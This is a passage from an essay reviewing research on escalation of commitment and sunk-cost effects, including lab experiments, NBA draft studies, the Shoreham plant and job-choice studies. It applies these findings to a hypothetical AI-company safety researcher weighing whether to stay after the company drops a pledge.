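If preference explains loyalty, the researcher who chose Anthropic will be no more loyal after bad news than a colleague who joined through the acquisition but would have picked it anyway. If people who joined through the acquisition leave sooner on average, that may only be because fewer of them wanted to work there, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the effect of choosing the company, as Staw's design did. Whether preference explains why safety staff stay in general depends on what they believed when they joined.

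### Evaluation bias

People who like a plan might avoid reading bad news about it, or they might read the bad news but give it less weight. Schultze and colleagues looked for both tendencies in four experiments at the University of Göttingen, using a German version of Staw's case.

Researchers had long believed, mainly because of a 1987 experiment by Conlon and Parks, that people in this position search for flattering evidence. Participants who were responsible for a failure preferred information about the project's past, which Conlon and Parks interpreted as a search for vindication. But each group had only 12 people, and the most popular item of information promised to explain past successes and failures. Other students surveyed by Schultze and colleagues rated that item as especially useful for making a good decision, so someone trying to work out what had gone wrong would ask for it too.

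In the first Göttingen experiment, about two-thirds of the 269 participants could request an expert's opinion either that the original decision had been right or that it had been wrong. Only 39% of those responsible for a failure asked for a supportive opinion, a slightly smaller share than in the other groups.

The second experiment, with 204 students, was designed to make a bias more likely. Students who made the first choice were told that their photograph and decisions would appear in a presentation at a scientific conference. Everyone could then read up to six of twelve expert reports, half of which recommended investing again. Students read nearly six on average and split them evenly between the two sides, whether or not they had made the first choice.

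The bias appeared in how people rated the reports. In the third experiment, 164 students chose four reports out of eight and rated each one from 0 to 10 for its credibility, its relevance and its author's expertise. Schultze and colleagues compared these ratings with those of 20 students who had no investment decision to make. In the fourth experiment, 204 students each received two reports in favour of reinvesting and two against. A positive score in the table means that people's ratings favoured reinvesting more than those of students who had no decision to make.

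| Experiment | Rating bias of those who chose | Rating bias of those who inherited | Reinvested by those who chose | Reinvested by those who inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | not measured | not measured | €10.0 million | €8.6 million |
| Third | +0.40 | −0.01 | €11.5 million | €8.7 million |
| Fourth | +0.17 | −0.31 | €10.1 million | €7.7 million |

In all three of these experiments the division was failing, and students could reinvest up to €20 million. The gaps in reinvestment equal 0.3 to 0.65 standard deviations, well above the average of about 0.15 that the Polish and American replications suggest. This strengthens the case that people put more into failing plans they chose. But these three experiments can't test Staw's claim that bad news widens the gap, because none included a successful division for comparison. The first experiment did include one, and among students who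 could request information, those who had chosen a failing division gave it hardly more than those who had inherited it (€3.7 million against €3.6 million, out of €8 million).

Schultze and colleagues then tested how much of the extra investment biased ratings could explain. If people who chose the division invest more partly because they rate the evidence differently, the link between choosing and investing should weaken once the analysis accounts for their ratings. On a standardised scale where 0 means no link, it fell from 0.31 to 0.21 in the third experiment and from 0.26 to 0.16 in the fourth. Biased ratings could therefore account for only about a third of the effect.

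This type of analysis cannot by itself show which came first, because students who had already decided to reinvest might have marked down the critical reports to match. The fourth experiment partly addressed this by giving some students well-argued reports and others weak ones, such as a case for reinvesting that discussed the Mongolian and Tibetan markets. Students reinvested €9.8 million when the case in favour was strong and €7.5 million when it was weak. They reinvested €7.7 million when the case against was strong and €9.7 million when it was weak. They were evidently using the reports to decide, so a biased reading of them could plausibly distort the decision. But the researchers could not assign people's biases at random, as they had the quality of the arguments.

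The fourth experiment also leaves it unclear which group misjudged the division. The ratings of students who had chosen it did not differ significantly from the neutral baseline, while those who had inherited it leaned towards withdrawal. Schultze and colleagues suggest adding 0.22 to both scores, because the neutral students had rated the negative reports that much higher. However, the scores already subtract the neutral students' ratings, so this correction counts the difference twice. It is safer to conclude only that the two groups differed by about half a point on an 11-point scale. Such a gap could arise because people inside a project judge it too kindly, because people outside judge it too harshly, or both.

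Evaluation bias is compatible with both preference and self-justification. People may judge evidence for a plan leniently because they like the plan or because they need it to have been right, and Schultze and colleagues leave open which it is. In either case, the person invests because she thinks the plan's prospects are good, much like the students in Arkes and Blumer's experiment who gave the half-built plane a better chance of success.

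The researcher at Anthropic would therefore read the new policy's critics as carefully as the company's announcement, but would conclude that the critics had argued badly. She could show a balanced reading list and honestly deny having avoided bad news. To detect the bias, someone would have to give the same documents to people with no stake in the company and compare their ratings with hers. Even then, a difference of half a point would show up only across many employees, because in one person it would look like an ordinary disagreement.

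### The urge to act

Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, propose that bad results make people want to do something. They build on a 2002 experiment by Zeelenberg and colleagues about two soccer coaches who both lose a match, one after changing the team and one after leaving it alone. Most people (78%) thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. When the teams had also lost their previous match, only 31% thought so, because people expect a coach to try something after a defeat.

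If the same is true of failing projects, people should favour whichever option looks like taking action. Feldman and Wong tested this with the radar-proof plane. In one version, the project would close unless the participant took action to authorise more money. In the other, the budget was already in place and the project would continue unless the participant took action to stop it. Participants rated how willing they were to continue, from 0 to 100.

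In the first experiment, with 82 students in Hong Kong, the average was 57 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping required it. Three further experiments, with American online workers and more Hong Kong students, found smaller gaps in the same direction, between 7.5 and 10.6 points. Across all four, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). For the last experiment, that figure uses the answers people gave after imagining how they would feel about success and failure. Using their first answers would lower it to about 0.33.

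Every participant had personally started the project, so these experiments do not explain why people who chose a plan invest more than people who inherited it. The urge to act could add to any of the other causes. Feldman and Wong suggest it may have contributed to earlier findings of escalation, because studies like Staw's described reinvesting as an active step.

Their own data make it doubtful that an urge to act explains why people continued with the plane. One version of the scenario, modelled on Arkes and Blumer's, did not specify which option counted as action. In the third experiment, 79 of the 101 people who read it thought the project would carry on if they did nothing, and 94 thought ending it required action. An urge to act would therefore have pushed most of them towards stopping.

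A job also continues unless someone ends it. When the researcher learns that Anthropic has dropped its pledge, the urge to act should make resigning more attractive than carrying on as before. But she could also act by moving to another safety team or leading an effort to write a replacement for the pledge. If her manager offers her that project, staying becomes a way to respond to the bad news, so she should be more likely to stay. The offer should work just as well on her colleague, because this explanation does not depend on who chose the company. However, Feldman and Wong used only one scenario, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions about real decisions until others have tested the idea elsewhere.

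## Which conditions make persistence more likely?

Whatever the underlying cause of persistence, the two conditions that matter most for someone deciding whether to leave a job are having already spent time on it and being close to finishing something. In hypothetical choices, people are more likely to continue a failing course if they have already spent time or money on it. They are also more willing to continue when the end is close, often reasonably, because finishing would take little more time or money. Experiments with real choices give much less consistent results.

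### What the pooled studies show

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combines more than 35 years of research on what leads people to escalate, and sorts the causes into four groups. Project factors are facts about the investment, such as how much of the work is done. Psychological factors concern the person deciding, such as whether she chose the project. Social factors involve other people, such as rivals or an audience. Structural factors are features of the organization, such as whether a department's survival depends on the project.

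Sleesman and colleagues complained that researchers had neglected social and structural factors. *The psychology of project termination*, published by the Project Management Institute, reports a count of 34 causes proposed in papers since 1978. Three (sunk cost, self-justification and closeness to completion) had received considerably more attention than the others. This gap makes the research harder to apply to employees, whose friends, managers and pay all affect whether they leave. Sleesman and three Michigan State researchers later reviewed escalation in groups as well as individuals. Delaware Public Media's *Why don't people give up when they're failing?* (2018) described that work for a general audience.

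A narrower 2015 meta-analysis examined how the amount of money already spent affects what people do next. It pooled 100 effect sizes (its abstract counts 98) from studies published between 1976 and 2013. On average, people who had spent more were about 0.5 standard deviations more inclined to stick with what they had spent the money on. But the results varied widely, and the reported statistics imply that about 93% of the variation came from differences between the studies rather than from chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation.

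The researchers separated two kinds of decision. In the first, people have fully paid for something and must decide whether to use it, like the man with the football ticket in a blizzard. In the second, they must put in more to get anything back, like the airline president with an unfinished plane. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations for the first kind and 0.44 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

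When people were deciding whether to use something they had paid for, the payment influenced them less as time passed. When they were deciding whether to finish something, the payment had more influence after a long delay. A job is closer to the second case, because an employee has to keep working to get the results she joined for. If the finding carries over to jobs, the years she has put in won't lose their influence on her over time, as the money spent on a theater ticket does.

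In the experiments where people reinvested at first but stopped as bad results accumulated, participants got new bad news each round. A delay alone gives people no new information about a project, which may explain why the delay findings seem to conflict with those experiments. The evidence on delay also comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

Older people showed a smaller sunk-cost effect when deciding whether to use something they had paid for. Familiarity with economics made no clear difference to either kind of decision, so knowing the rule about sunk costs may not protect people much.

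Averages like these may be too high if researchers tend to publish only their successes. The 2015 team addressed this with a "fail-safe" number, the number of unpublished studies with an average effect of zero that would pull the overall average down to 0.2. With 100 results averaging 0.496, the formula gives:

100 × (0.496 / 0.2 − 1) = 148

The formula doesn't estimate how many unpublished studies exist or detect whether researchers tried several analyses and published the one that worked, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds.

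A registered report, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone has collected the data, is a better check. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is a registered report with 821 American participants. In a scenario about choosing between projects, having already spent money on one had an effect equivalent to about 0.47 standard deviations. The published average therefore looks about right for imagined choices, although it may still be too high for real ones.

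### Spent time and spent money

Arkes and Blumer's theater experiment, in which full-price buyers used more tickets than discount buyers early in the season, became the model for later field experiments on real purchases, but its evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Across the whole season, the price people paid had no significant effect on how many tickets they used. Arkes and Blumer found their effect by testing the first half separately, and the differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Oddly, a $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 one did.

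Another problem, raised in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025), is that people may take a higher price as a sign of better plays. The ticket seller told discount buyers that the lower price was a promotion, which makes this less likely. Later field experiments that also relied on discounts mostly found no sunk cost effect. Households in Zambia that paid more for a water treatment did not use it more, and studies of mosquito nets and extra tutoring found no effect either. But an experiment in Ecuador found higher attendance at schools where families had paid for the uniform.

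Employees mostly spend time rather than money, and for many years the standard view was that people find spent time easier to ignore than spent money. Dilip Soman reported this in 2001 and suggested three reasons: people cannot store or replace time, they find it harder to add up than money, and they have less practice keeping track of it. Petrov and colleagues repeated three of Soman's experiments. The table shows the results of the first two on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum effect).

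| Comparison | Soman (2001) | Petrov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two tickets: costs in money against costs in time | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Choosing a project: some money spent against none | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Choosing a project: some time spent against none | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The ticket experiment again found a difference between time and money, though a smaller one, but the project experiment did not. Soman's participants had ignored the time they had spent, while the new participants were influenced by it at least as much as by money.

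The two results may be compatible, because the ticket scenario tested whether people respond to how much they have spent, while the project scenario tested whether they respond to having spent anything. People may treat the time they have put in as a reason to continue without keeping close track of the amount. If so, the researcher at Anthropic would have felt some pull to continue after her first year, and it might not be much stronger after her fifth.

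Soman's fifth experiment suggested that teaching people to put a price on their time makes them reluctant to abandon something they have spent time on, as they are when they have spent money. Petrov and colleagues found no sign of this when they repeated the experiment, but their participants read a short passage, whereas Soman's took a class. So there is little reason to think that an employee who works out what she could have earned elsewhere will find it harder to disregard the years she has spent.

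Evidence on whether effort also makes people more likely to persist is mixed. In 2009 Cunha and Caldieraro reported that people stuck with a product more often if choosing it had taken more mental work, but Otto's direct replications in 2010 failed. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) thought effort might matter more when people get nothing unless they continue. They tested 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online.

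Participants saw a long series of imaginary projects, each with a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success. They had to solve an arithmetic problem to invest in one. Some projects then required a second problem, and participants could solve it or abandon the project. For a project with a 50% chance of success, the reported regression implies that a typical laboratory participant agreed to invest about 75% of the time before solving any problems and 93% of the time after solving one. For online participants, the figures were 62% and 93%.

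The difficulty of the first problem mattered much less. People who had solved a harder one were more willing to continue only if the next problem was hard too. Bogdanov and colleagues interpret this as a sunk-cost effect that grows with effort, but selection could produce the same pattern. Participants who had solved a hard problem must have agreed to do one, so this group would include more people who don't mind hard problems. Selection would also complicate studies of long-serving employees, because people who are less willing to stay are more likely to have left already.

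### Being nearly finished

In 1990 Howard Garland found that people's willingness to put more money into a project rose steadily with the share of its budget already spent. With a fixed budget, spending more also leaves less to pay and brings the project closer to completion, so the experiment could not separate the effect of sunk costs from the effects of these other two changes.

In 1993 Conlon and Garland varied the amount already spent on a project independently of how close it was to completion. People were more willing to continue when the project was closer to completion, but not when more had been spent. Boehne and Paese reached the same conclusion in 2000. The effect attributed to sunk costs in many earlier experiments may therefore have come from projects being nearly finished.

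Earlier spending can make a project cheaper to finish, as with the airline president's plane, and that is a good reason to continue. Suppose a product will cost $10 million to develop and will bring in only $3 million. If the company has spent $1 million, it should stop, because finishing would cost another $9 million. If it has spent $9 million, it should finish, because spending another $1 million will bring in $3 million. The whole project will still lose $7 million, and an outsider may call the last payment a waste, but stopping would lose $9 million.

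People may also want to finish just for the sake of finishing, as when someone reads the last chapters of a novel they no longer enjoy. Researchers can detect this by making the remaining cost higher than the value of the result. If finishing the product took another $4 million and brought in only $3 million, paying to finish it would be a mistake, however little work remained.

The effort experiments by Bogdanov and colleagues did not separate these motives. Participants considering a new project knew that it might require solving two problems, and two-thirds of the projects were designed to. Those who had already solved the first problem had only one left. Some of the increase from 75% to 93% could therefore be a sensible response to having less work left.

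Completion also seems to matter outside the laboratory. In an analysis of software projects, a measure of completion correctly classified more than 70% of the projects that had escalated and more than 70% of those that had not. It distinguished the two groups better than measures based on self-justification, fear of loss or conflicts of interest between managers and owners.

Research jobs rarely have a clear end point. Suppose a third member of the researcher's team is two months away from finishing a set of safety tests, and Anthropic will use the tests only if someone finishes them. Staying two more months may be worth it, even if he now thinks the company is on the wrong path. But if he starts each new project before the last one ends, he will always be in the middle of something and have a respectable reason to stay. Wanting to finish his current work can justify staying for years only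 if each new project is worth starting on its own merits.

### Experiments with real choices

Most of the evidence so far comes from surveys in which people imagine what they would do. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the survey findings as well documented but those from actual behavior as limited and inconsistent. Three experiments with money at stake illustrate this inconsistency.

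In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had online workers spend about five minutes counting letters in blocks of Latin text. The 268 who did well enough earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. They could then swap it for a ticket with a 20% chance of winning the same $10. Swapping had no drawback, yet 23% kept their original ticket.

Some people keep whatever they have, even if they did nothing to get it. To measure this, Ronayne and colleagues gave the worse ticket to another 197 people without making them work for it, and 7% kept it. All 25 people who started with neither ticket chose the better one. Working for the ticket therefore raised the share who kept it by 16 percentage points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which is close to the average effect for imagined choices.

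People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they check the first answer that comes to mind, were less likely to make the mistake, as were people with better verbal reasoning. These results don't show that careful thinkers avoid the same mistake in their careers, because an employee can't check whether another job would do more good as quickly as someone can check that 20% is better than 10%.

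Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, gave participants a two-stage investment and did not find the usual sunk-cost effect. If anything, people who had paid more at the start were less committed to continuing, according to the summary by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. Chip Heath's 1995 work on mental budgets offers one possible explanation. People who set aside a fixed amount for an activity may feel they have done enough once they have spent it, and so stop too early. An employee who privately gave herself two years to change the company might leave when they are up, even if her influence has just begun to grow.

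Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a much larger online experiment with 1,806 people. Participants agreed to buy a ticket to a paid counting game, knowing that the price would turn out to be $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Because everyone knew the possible prices in advance, nobody could take a high one as a sign of a better game. People played for 13.8 minutes on average, and those who paid the highest price played only about 1.1 minutes longer than those who paid the lowest. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, even on a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.054).

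The researchers had designed the prices to make an effect more likely. In their model, people want to reach a target such as breaking even, and if they haven't reached it, they continue past the point where they would normally stop. Someone who paid $0.50 soon gets ahead and stops when the game becomes tedious, while someone who paid $2.50 is still behind at that point and plays on. A higher price therefore matters only if it moves people from gain to loss, which could explain why discounts have so often had no effect. The prices in this experiment did move people into loss, yet the effect was still tiny.

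A second experiment used a browser extension to change how long people had to wait before they could skip a YouTube advertisement. A longer wait did not make people watch more of the video afterwards. It did make them more likely to leave before the video began, presumably because part of the wait was still ahead of them and so was not yet a sunk cost.

These experiments differ in too many ways for anyone to say exactly why their results diverge. One plausible reason is that the letter counters had earned something they could keep, while people in the counting game had paid an entry fee and owned nothing afterwards. A job is more like the letter counters' situation, since an employee has usually worked for her position. But some of what she would lose by leaving is not a sunk cost, so her reluctance to leave is a poor measure of any bias.

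Safety staff also have to consider whether continuing could hurt other people. *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in experiments with imagined situations, past investments had less influence when continuing would harm others. Someone who comes to believe that Anthropic is endangering the public might therefore find it easier than most people to disregard the years she has spent there. But if she still accepts the frontier-presence premise, she will think that leaving puts people at risk, and concern for others will give her another reason to stay.

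## Does it happen in real organizations and careers?

Bank executives, supervisors and basketball teams all seem to favour the people and projects they chose. It is much harder to show that this is a mistake, because people usually have reasons to think well of what they choose. There is less evidence about careers, and it is older. People like an employer more just after accepting its offer and less after a year of working there. They are also more likely to stay if they felt free to choose the job and thought the choice would be hard to undo.

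Field evidence is scarce. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, counted only four studies that covered many real decisions and reported harmful escalation. These were on bank loans, staff appraisals, small businesses and professional basketball.

### Banks, supervisors and founders

When a borrower stops paying, a bank can set money aside for the expected loss (a provision) or accept that the money is gone (a write-off). The executives who approved the loan may be slow to do either. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted both provisions and write-offs. Neither predicted turnover, so the banks were probably not just replacing executives whose loans had gone bad.

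Camerer and Weber point out that honest disagreement could produce the same pattern. An executive who approved a loan presumably thought well of the borrower. It takes more bad news to change her mind than to convince a successor who never shared her opinion, even if both respond sensibly to each missed payment.

Career incentives could also produce escalation. Suppose a bank's directors can tell which executives are good judges of borrowers only by how their loans turn out. An executive who learns that a loan is failing can write it off, which makes her look like a poor judge, or extend it and hope the borrower recovers. Extending it may be best for her even if it is bad for the bank. She could do this knowing that the loan is bad, so the bank would escalate without any distortion in her thinking. Her successor has the opposite incentive, because he can blame early losses on her and take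 credit for any later recovery.

Camerer and Weber expect that if reputation causes escalation, people with secure jobs or little career left to protect will escalate less. Someone who mainly wants to feel that she was right should be reluctant to write off her loans even if her job is secure.

David Schoorman's 1988 appraisal study used supervisors' ratings of 354 clerical workers in a large public organization. Supervisors who had taken part in hiring a worker and agreed with the decision gave higher ratings than supervisors who had played no part in it. Those who had taken part but had wanted someone else gave lower ratings.

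The low ratings from overruled supervisors suggest that people don't defend a decision just because they took part in it. Whether they agreed with it seems to matter, which fits the preference effect. But the supervisors may also have been right about the candidates. They had met them, and some of what they noticed at the interview may have shown up later in the work. They may also have given more help to the people they had wanted. Schoorman had no measure of performance independent of the supervisors' opinions.

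A laboratory study, *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, controlled how employees came to work for a manager. Some managers hired their employees, some were given employees they had explicitly not hired, and some were given employees without having any say. In all four versions of the experiment, managers either favoured the people they had hired or marked down the people they had not. This makes it more likely that some of Schoorman's result was due to bias.

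McCarthy, Schoorman and Cooper reported in 1993 that small-business owners who had started their firms invested more in them than owners who had bought theirs. But founders may simply be more optimistic than buyers, and Camerer and Weber note that the study did not rule out differing beliefs as an explanation.

### Basketball

Professional basketball provides better evidence because everyone can see how well each player is doing. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. A team pays an early pick a higher salary and passes up more players to choose him. But these are sunk costs once the team has used the pick, so a coach who wants to win should play whoever is best now.

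*Sunk Costs in the NBA* (Staw and Hoang, 1995) tested whether basketball teams stay committed to players they drafted early, using players from the first two rounds of the 1980 to 1986 drafts. Earlier picks got more time on court even after accounting for scoring, "toughness" (such as rebounds and blocked shots), "quickness" (assists and steals), injuries and trades. In a player's second season, being drafted one place earlier went with 22.8 more minutes of play. The difference between the first pick and the 29th was therefore about 638 minutes, in a league where few players exceed 3,000 minutes a season. Earlier picks also lasted longer in the league and were less likely to change teams.

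Camerer and Weber expected the effect to disappear once they accounted for explanations other than escalation. They collected new data on 229 players from the 1986 to 1991 drafts and got almost the same result with the original method. But weak teams pick first, so an early pick may play a lot because his team has nobody better. To account for this, they added statistics on the teammates who could have played instead.

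A high draft place may also reflect ability that a player's statistics miss. To allow for this, they worked in two steps:

1. They predicted each player's performance in a season from his earlier performance, his draft place and other facts about him and his team.
2. They used the predicted performance to explain his playing time, and checked whether his draft place still made a difference.

The second step still found an effect of draft place, though it was smaller and soon faded. There should have been no further effect if draft place mattered only as a clue to ability.

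| Analysis | Minutes per draft place, second season | Minutes per draft place, fifth season |
|---|---|---|
| Staw and Hoang | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| Camerer and Weber, original method | 22 | 11 |
| Camerer and Weber, two-step method | 14 | 2 |

With the two-step method, the effect was statistically significant in the second and third seasons but not in the fourth or fifth. Camerer and Weber concluded that the effect was roughly half as large and half as persistent as earlier results had suggested. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, describe the version Camerer and Weber published in 1999 and give a larger figure for the third season, almost 30 minutes per place. They agree that there was no significant effect after that season.

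Even the remaining effect may not come from self-justification. The team that drafts a player is often the one that overestimated him most, and it may take a couple of seasons to realize its mistake. Teams may also play popular draftees to sell tickets. Camerer and Weber considered measuring popularity by trading card prices, but the prices hardly varied after 1990.

Trades offer a more direct test, because a team that trades for a player has no draft decision to defend. If teams overplay early picks to justify choosing them, those players' advantage in playing time should shrink after a trade. Camerer and Weber looked for this, and the result was generally not significant or did not help explain the effect of draft order. There may have been too few traded players for a clear answer, but the result does not support the idea that teams were defending their own decisions.

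Later studies disagree about whether the effect exists. Leeds and colleagues compared players on either side of the line between the first and second rounds of the draft. Since 1995, first-round picks have received guaranteed three-year contracts on a fixed pay scale, while second-round picks usually get less money and often no guarantee. The last player picked in the first round and the first picked in the second should be about equally good, so a jump in playing time between them would suggest that the larger commitment mattered. Leeds and colleagues found little or no jump there, or between the earliest picks, known as lottery picks, and the rest of the first round.

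In American football, however, *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in the National Football League* used a similar method and found that a player who took up 10% more of his team's salary cap started 2.7 more games. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes a study in which the better paid of two equally good basketball players got slightly more time on court.

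A small, temporary effect in basketball is plausible but not established. If teams do take three seasons to stop overrating a player whose results they see every night, employees of an AI company could take much longer to stop overrating their own influence, because they get far less feedback and much of it is ambiguous. Poor feedback would slow down even an unbiased person, so a long delay would not show that someone was escalating their commitment.

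### The Shoreham nuclear plant

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company, a New York electricity supplier, announced plans to build a nuclear plant at Shoreham for an estimated $75 million. According to Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, the cost rose to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years. The company then abandoned the plant under an agreement with New York State, before it began operating.

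Ross and Staw used the case to support a model in which the reasons for persisting change over time. At first, the project continues because of its apparent economic benefits. When problems appear, psychological forces become more important, because the people who backed the project want it to succeed and may interpret the evidence too favorably. Later, the organization becomes tied to the project, and the organization's finances and political relationships can keep the work going even if individual managers have lost faith in it.

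The plant's history makes the last stage easy to understand. Construction began in the early 1970s. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the plant faced large protests, and in 1983 Suffolk County decided that it could not evacuate the area safely. The company finished building in 1984 anyway. By then it had spent so much on Shoreham that abandoning the plant without recovering any of the money could have bankrupted the company. It could recover much of the cost from customers if the plant operated, but might not be able to if it abandoned the plant. A new chief executive with no attachment to the original decision would have faced the same problem.

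Under its agreement with the state, the company gave up the plant for one dollar and was allowed to raise its electricity rates. It could now stop without going bankrupt, and nobody had to persuade the managers that the 1966 decision was wrong.

Gwern, in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, argues that many famous examples of sunk-cost thinking in large organizations are probably explained by the interests of the people making the decisions. The British and French governments kept paying for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, although it was a commercial failure. A government's losses need not fall on the people who decide its spending, and Gwern attributes the continued funding to coalitions of politicians and officials who found it in their interest to continue at each stage.

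Shoreham is also a case that people chose to study because it ended badly. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire went far over budget too, and Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation. The plant's main owner went bankrupt in 1988. But Seabrook opened in 1990 and has produced electricity for decades. In 1985, an observer would have had trouble telling which company was making the mistake.

For the same reason, we can't infer much about what an AI company's employees believe from the company sticking to its strategy. Investors, customers and competitors can keep it on course after some staff have stopped believing in the strategy. The best evidence on whether employees stay because they chose the job comes from people starting their careers.

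### People who chose their employer

Dunegan and colleagues distinguish escalation from ordinary commitment to a job, but say that escalation can develop in a decision about a job. Researchers have mostly studied ordinary commitment, by asking people how they feel about an employer before and after they choose it.

In 1966 Victor Vroom reported on 49 business students about to finish graduate school. Each named the three organizations they most wanted to work for and rated how attractive they were, before and after accepting a job. Students rated the employer they had picked higher the second time, and those they had turned down lower. Vroom explained this as a way of reducing cognitive dissonance.

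A simpler explanation is that students' ratings vary from day to day. Suppose a student would on average rate one company 8 out of 10 and another 7, but on the day of the first survey he gives both 7.5. He then accepts the job at the company he prefers, and in the second survey he rates them 8 and 7. The gap appears to have grown after the choice, although his preferences never changed. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this problem affects many studies that compare ratings before and after a free choice. Students could also have learned more about the companies between the two surveys.

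Vroom and Edward Deci surveyed the same graduates again after one year of work and after three and a half. By the end of the first year, the graduates found their chosen employers much less attractive, and their ratings were still low at the later survey. In 1975 Edward Lawler and three colleagues reported a similar rise and fall among accounting students who took jobs with accounting firms.

If people kept defending their choice, we would expect their ratings to fall less than they did. The graduates had more invested in their employers after a year than when they accepted the job, yet they liked them less. The most likely reason is that recruiters had made the jobs sound better than they were, and the graduates then saw the work for themselves. But neither study had a comparison group of people assigned to an employer, who might have become even more disappointed, so we can't tell whether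 having chosen the job limited the drop in ratings.

They do suggest that when someone gives an opinion matters. When the researcher told her friends in 2024 that joining Anthropic was the right move, she was probably near her most enthusiastic. By February 2026 she had spent more than a year seeing how the company worked. If she still thought well of it then, that would be better evidence about the company than what she said when she joined.

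Charles O'Reilly and David Caldwell came closer to testing why people stay. Their 1981 study followed recent MBA graduates who had described how they chose their jobs. Those who felt they had chosen freely, and that the decision would be hard to reverse, were more satisfied and more committed about six months later, and less likely to have left after about two years.

Self-justification would explain this, since people who chose freely have nobody else to blame and people who feel stuck have more reason to make the best of their jobs. But the graduates' opportunities could also explain it. Someone with three good offers will say he chose freely, and he will probably end up in a better job than someone with one poor offer. He may like the job and stay because it is good. Tett and Meyer (1993) describe the view that commitment to a company grows out of job satisfaction, and on that view a good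 job could explain the whole pattern.

A much larger survey tested a related idea, that people who are committed to a job but get little outside reward for it may persuade themselves that they like it for other reasons. *Effects of Job Alternatives, Extrinsic Rewards, and Behavioral Commitment* (1980) used 4,058 American college teachers' answers to a 1969 survey. Higher pay went with greater satisfaction only among teachers who were not yet committed to their institution. The theory predicts this, but a single survey can't rule out the possibility that teachers who care little about money are also the ones who settle down in academic jobs.

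### Officer cadets and the draft lottery

The best evidence comes from a draft lottery. *The Attitudinal and Behavioral Consequences of Changing a Major Organizational Reward* (Staw, 1973) studied young men who had joined the Army's officer training program at American colleges, many of them partly to avoid conscription during the Vietnam War. In December 1969 the government held a lottery that gave every eligible man a number based on his birthday. Men with low numbers would be called up first and men with high numbers were safe, so chance decided who lost their reason for having joined.

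A cadet with a high number had therefore lost one of his main reasons for being in the program. Staw compared two theories of how such a cadet would react. According to March and Simon's theory of inducements and contributions, people stay and work hard as long as what they get from an organization is worth what they give, so the cadet should lose interest. Under Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, a cadet who could no longer leave would need a new reason for being there, and might find one by deciding that he liked the training.

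Among cadets who had not signed a binding contract, men with high numbers were more likely to quit than men with low numbers. Among those who had signed, men with high numbers came to like the program more than men with low numbers did, and they got better grades in it.

The comparison between cadets with high and low draft numbers is strong because they did not choose their numbers. Officials mixed the birthdays badly, so men born late in the year tended to get low numbers, but that is unlikely to have affected how much they enjoyed officer training. The comparison between signed and unsigned cadets is weaker because the men chose whether to sign. Those who signed may have been more interested in the Army or further along in college, so they might have reacted differently to losing their original reason for joining even without a contract.

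Like these cadets, the researcher at Anthropic lost part of her reason for joining when the company withdrew its pause pledge. But she has signed nothing that forces her to stay, so she is closer to the unsigned cadets, who tended to leave when their reason disappeared. If she stays, it could be because the pledge mattered less to her than she had said, because she has other good reasons, or because she would lose more by leaving than they did.

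These studies measured how attractive people found an organization, how satisfied or committed they felt, or whether they had left. None measured whether people believed in their employer's strategy. A cadet could come to enjoy his training without changing his mind about the war. Similarly, safety researchers may love their colleagues and their work while doubting that their presence makes the company any safer. High satisfaction and low turnover would not show that they still accepted the frontier-presence premise, or that accepting it was a mistake.

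### Side bets

In a 1960 article, the sociologist Howard Becker argued that people become committed to a course of action when they stake something else on continuing it. These stakes, which he called "side bets", can explain why people stay whether or not they are satisfied or believe in what they are doing.

Becker's example is a man who offers $16,000 for a house when the seller wants $20,000. The buyer then proves that he has bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying the seller's price would now cost him $25,000 in total, so the seller knows he is unlikely to give in.

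Most people place side bets less deliberately. Becker describes a man who takes a new job and gets a better offer two months later. Other people think anyone who changes jobs too often is unreliable, so he finds that he has staked his reputation on staying for at least a year. A pension that an employee would lose by leaving works the same way. A mortgage near the office, a child's school or a work visa might too. For the researcher who joined Anthropic, the friend who followed her there could be another side bet.

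A side bet, such as unvested shares, is something a person could still lose by leaving, so unlike a sunk cost, it is relevant to the decision. The two are easy to confuse because both build up over the years. If the researcher would lose her visa by leaving, staying may be the best choice for her even if she expects to have no influence on the company.

Side bets could explain part of what O'Reilly and Caldwell found. Graduates who had moved their families across the country would say that their decision was hard to reverse, and would be less likely to leave because moving again would be expensive. But side bets do not explain why they were also more satisfied. Self-justification could explain both results, but people may also make bigger moves for better jobs, which could explain both too.

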